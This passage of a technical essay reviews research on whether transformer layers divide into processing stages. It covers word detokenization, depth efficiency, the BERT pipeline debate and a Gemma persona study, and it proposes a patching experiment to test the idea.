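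Transformers can tolerate this because each layer adds to a running sum, and most of the sum survives when one addition is missing. The results are clear evidence that the first layer does something the others can't replace, but they are less informative about the middle layers. If feature building ended at a sharp boundary, swapping the two layers on either side of it should do more damage than swapping two layers within a stage. The researchers describe no such increase, but this is a weak test because each layer moves by only one place. Moving a layer from 30% to 70% of the model's depth would be a stronger test.

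The proposed boundary halfway through the model is based on other measurements. The logit lens's prediction hardly gets closer to the model's final prediction in the first half, then approaches it quickly as prediction neurons become common. Their number peaks at about 85% of the depth, after which suppression neurons predominate.

The researchers also tested whether these neurons work as a group. They trained classifiers on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several prediction neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own predictions.

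They call their evidence tentative. Stages can overlap, the boundaries between them are fuzzy, and averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

### How models join split words

Of the four stages, detokenization has the strongest evidence. A tokenizer may cut "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and the model then has to treat the two pieces as one word.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this step by artificially splitting words that have their own token and comparing each split word with the intact one. They measured the cosine similarity between the two residual streams at the word's last token, near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7B, the similarity between "po" + "or" and "poor" is 0.91, so the model rebuilds the word well, but the similarity between "err" + "or" and "error" is only 0.48.

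These two words end in the same piece, so any difference between them must come from the piece before. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention step from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how much closer the failed run came to the successful run's word:

gap closed = (score after copying − score of failed run) / (score of successful run − score of failed run)

Over many such pairs, copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful runs averaged 0.91, so the copy closed 53% of the gap (0.25 of 0.47). No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs.

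The next test used pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Attention therefore had almost the same information to bring in both runs, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the MLP output at layer 1 closed 53%. So attention carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

In a control test on ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention copy closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. This difference makes it much less likely that the split-word result reflects what early attention does with any text.

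Both steps appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6% to 30% of layers. The range is wide mainly because models encode token position in different ways. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, joined two-piece words within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten layers. The table gives the first layer at which copying the residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap.

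| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | Distance penalty | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

BLOOM uses more than half its layers to join a word split into four pieces. In the four-stage scheme, the model is by then in the third stage, turning finished features into predictions, so the first stage can overlap with the next two. The experiment also leaves out the rare names and technical terms that tokenizers always split, because they have no intact version to compare with.

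In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the same step in GPT-2 without running any text through the model. They separated the scores in the first attention layer into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. The position parts give higher scores to nearby tokens. In some attention heads, the token parts give higher scores to tokens that belong together. For example, two heads give their highest score for "iens" to "sap", as in "sapiens".

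These weights allow the first layer to gather the right pieces, but they don't show that the process ends there. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3% of the gap by copying the residual stream at layer 1.

### Where the persona study's layers fall

The upper end of the 6–30% range comes from models with learned positions, whereas Gemma 3 uses rotary encoding, like Gemma 2. Gemma-2-2B joins even four-piece words by layer 5 of 26. At the same relative depth, Gemma-3-4B-IT would finish joining them at layer 6 or 7, before layer 9, which is at 26% of the model's depth.

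Layer 9 therefore probably comes after word joining. In the persona study, "early" means the shallowest of the three layers Danilov and colleagues sampled, not the first stage of processing.

In the four-stage scheme, layer 9 would fall in feature engineering, layer 17 at the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, and layer 22 in prediction ensembling. The number of Tone and Concept features grows mostly between layers 9 and 17, so most of this growth happens within feature engineering, with little change after the proposed boundary.

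This is consistent with the scheme, under which features should become more abstract during that stage. But it means the persona results are not evidence for a boundary between two of the four stages. None of the stages is "operational" in Danilov and colleagues' sense.

### A change halfway through

Work on whether models use their depth efficiently has produced better evidence for a division between the first and second halves. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten random school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

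effect = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is what the later layer normally adds, and Δ′ is what it adds after the skip. If Δ is (3, 4) and Δ′ is (3, 1), their difference has length 3 and Δ has length 5, so the effect is 3/5 = 0.6.

Layers in the first half had large effects on later layers, while layers in the second half had small ones. The second half still mattered for predicting the next word, but when the researchers skipped those layers only at earlier tokens, the processing of later tokens hardly changed, except for a few layers at the top. They conclude that the first half gathers and builds information, while the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

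This is stronger evidence for a functional division than a list of features, because it concerns how layers affect the rest of the computation. It may also be relevant to the persona results. If Gemma-3-4B-IT works the same way, a feature at layer 22 mostly affects the next word, and the information that keeps a long reply in character reaches later tokens through shallower layers.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, come closest to independently supporting the order Danilov and colleagues propose. They asked Pythia-6.9B multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They replaced the residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the residual stream from a task in which the model labels a text as positive or negative.

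The model still answered with a letter after a replacement in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a replacement in the later layers. In tuned-lens readings, the valid options also came to rank highest in the first half of the layers, before the model chose between them. So the model determines the form of the answer before its content.

A multiple-choice answer is much simpler than a persona, though. The experiment also shows when the answer position has received the necessary information from the prompt, but it doesn't quite show that early layers specialise in the form of an answer. Later layers might be able to do the same work if the information reached them later.

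### Disagreement over the number of stages

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a different, three-stage account by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which a model mixes information between tokens, then compresses it, then refines its prediction. Mixing often peaks early, but in Llama models it can also be high in the middle layers.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes dividing a model's layers into stages for conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. A model asked for the capital of France would encode the question, derive "Paris" and put the answer into words. The paper uses this division to choose which layers to train.

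All these schemes begin with a stage that takes in the input and end with one that produces the output. They differ most on the middle layers, which include all three of the persona study's layers.

Even the boundary between the two halves is hard to place. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured every layer of several Qwen2.5 models, along with versions trained on long chains of reasoning. They used three markers for the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction:

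- the layer where additions to the residual stream switch from opposing what is already there to reinforcing it
- the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens start to overlap substantially with the final top five

On school maths problems, these markers put the boundary in one 28-layer reasoning model at layers 16, 24 and 25 (numbered from zero), which are 61%, 89% and 93% of the way through. For each marker, the relative position was fairly stable across model sizes and difficulty levels, although the second marker put it at 7% in one small model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens markers are somewhat unstable.

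Similar structure appears in transformers that don't process language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 variants of protein models and found that the computation most useful for later tasks often sits in a subset of layers, while the rest mainly make small refinements. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found blocks of similar layers in models for tabular data, but argues that their stages overlap and fall at different depths than in language models. Layers may therefore commonly divide into stages in transformers, but these stages don't seem to occur at fixed depths.

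### From a layer's content to its job

The features at a layer describe what is in the residual stream there. Inferring the layer's function from that description requires several more steps.

The layer may have inherited its content from an earlier layer or, through attention, from another token. A defender of the stage view could fairly count moving content to where the reply begins as a function, since most of the growth in the persona study comes from the newline before the reply. But this changes the claim from "the middle layers create the content" to "the middle layers move it". Copying attention and MLP outputs separately, as Busigin and Pinter did, could distinguish the two.

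A model may also carry information that it doesn't use. The persona study partly accounts for this because Danilov and colleagues steered with every feature they classified, but removing single features rarely changed the behaviour.

With only three layers sampled, the counts also can't show whether the change between layers 9 and 17 is steady or sudden. A stage can exist even if nobody knows its exact limits, but a steady increase would give no reason to draw a boundary anywhere, so the claim that there are two stages depends on the missing layers. The disagreement between Hu and colleagues' markers suggests that even measuring every layer would not settle the question unless researchers first agreed on what a boundary should look like.

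Comparisons between models also rely on the assumption that layers at the same relative depth do similar work. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. But both models belong to one family, and a good map shows only that two layers hold similar information, which they may use differently.

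Models of similar size and depth can join the pieces of a word at different layers. OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B both have 32 layers, but OPT takes until layer 10 to join two pieces, while Llama takes only until layer 2. At layer 5, OPT would still be joining the pieces and Llama would already have finished, so comparing the two models there would compare different stages of processing.

### Different tokens, different layers

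Assigning each stage to fixed layers for a whole model also hides large differences between tokens. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the token a model finally predicts first ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" ranked top from around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. In Pythia's three-token answers to factual questions, the first token ranked top at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12.

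Common words lead partly because early layers default to frequent tokens. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, and almost 80% of those predictions changed by the final layer. A correct "the" at layer 5 may therefore be a default that happened to be right. But the order of words was similar when the researchers recorded the last time a word crossed a given rank instead of the first, so these defaults probably don't explain the whole lead.

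These results seem to conflict with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found that models did not use deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues found the same for tasks of different difficulty. But Gupta and colleagues track the layer at which a word becomes the model's top prediction, while Csordás and colleagues measure which layers affect the processing of later tokens, averaged over a problem. A model could use the same layers for hard and easy problems and still settle on easy words in earlier layers than hard ones.

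### What happened with BERT

Averages can make differences like these look like a sequence, as an earlier debate shows. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained small classifiers to read linguistic information from the layers of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. This information included parts of speech, grammatical structure, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. On average, it appeared in roughly that order, which is also the order in which older language software processed a sentence.

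One of their measures gave each classifier access to one more layer at a time and recorded the improvement Δ(ℓ) at each layer ℓ:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose classifiers solve 90% of part-of-speech cases at layer 2 and 10% at layer 20. The expected layer is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. If they solve 60% of reference cases at layer 2 and 40% at layer 20, the expected layer for reference is 9.2, more than five layers later. The averages differ only because a larger share of the reference cases is hard. The classifiers solve both tasks at the same two layers, and in most sentences they could solve both at the same layer.

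The real data partly fit this pattern. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 of the 24-layer model, because simple cues were enough for easy examples. But when classifiers could use all layers at once, they gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. The same task could therefore appear to be handled in early or late layers, depending on the measure.

Individual sentences also departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, meaning the team, after identifying "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked", so a supposedly later step corrected an earlier one. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the pipeline holds in aggregate but not for every sentence.

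Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this study and a similar one and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of layers. Their probe also accounted for token position, training rounds and random seeds. They concluded that BERT has linguistic structure, but layers alone can't explain it.

The persona study's counts could mislead in the same way, because each layer's total combines several tokens. If content features appear at different layers for different tokens, the totals can look like a steady shift from operational features to content even though no single token follows that sequence. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAEs make this more plausible, since the layer at which a feature was active often changed from token to token. Counting features separately for each token at every layer would show whether individual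 tokens follow the sequence.

### Three claims of increasing strength

People who say that layers have different roles may mean different things. The table separates three claims, each needing more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Current support |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of features shifts with depth | Counts at many layers, with comparable SAEs and blind labelling | Good for Tone and Concept features in Gemma, weaker for "operational" ones |
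| Some computations concentrate at some depths | Interventions at every layer that change one computation much more than others | Strong for word joining, fairly good for refining the next word, limited for choosing a speaker |
| Layers form separate modules | Boundaries that hold for different tokens and tasks, and layers that cannot do each other's work | Little, with some evidence against it |

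The mix of features can shift from layer to layer even if every layer contributes to every function. Showing that a function is concentrated in certain layers requires causal evidence. For personas, the best such evidence is the small set of style heads that Izawa and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama, but those heads are well past the first quarter of the layers. There is no comparable evidence that the choice of speaker happens at layer 9 in Gemma.

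It is even harder to establish that layers form separate modules. The middle layers are robust to deletion, which suggests that much of what they do overlaps, and Hoang and colleagues found features for operations and for facts in the same layer.

A model may contain functional modules that don't line up with its layers. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into modules and labelled them with functions such as programming, mathematics and writing. The number of neurons each module had in a layer varied with depth. However, this grouping may not reflect how the model works.

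### An experiment to tell them apart

The persona study can't separate a speaker from that speaker's tone and favourite subjects, because its dog is childlike and its robot talks about machinery. A better test would vary speaker, tone and subject independently, for example by having the dog discuss luggage formally and the robot discuss gardening in a childlike tone.

Researchers could then write pairs of prompts for Gemma-3-4B-IT that have the same number of tokens and differ in only one respect, such as the speaker. They would copy the attention or MLP outputs from one run into the other, in blocks of about four neighbouring layers because the rest of the model might undo a change to a single layer. A judge who didn't know which layers had changed would score the speaker, tone and subject of each reply. Researchers would then use the gap-closed formula to plot a curve for each of the three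 across all 34 layers. Copying from an unrelated prompt would show how much of each effect comes from the disruption itself.

The curves for speaker, tone and subject should have roughly the same shape if only the mix of features shifts, even though the SAE counts change with depth, but they should peak in different places if the model handles each kind of information mainly at certain depths. If layer 9 is an operational stage, the speaker curve should peak near it, and the tone and subject curves should peak later. The curves could still overlap, and the peaks could move when researchers repeat the test on one token at a time.

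If the layers formed separate modules, the curves would overlap little and the boundaries between modules would stay in place across tokens and prompts. Deleting a block of layers around layer 9 should change who speaks without making a formal reply childlike. Moving a layer within its own module should also do much less damage than moving it the same distance into another module.
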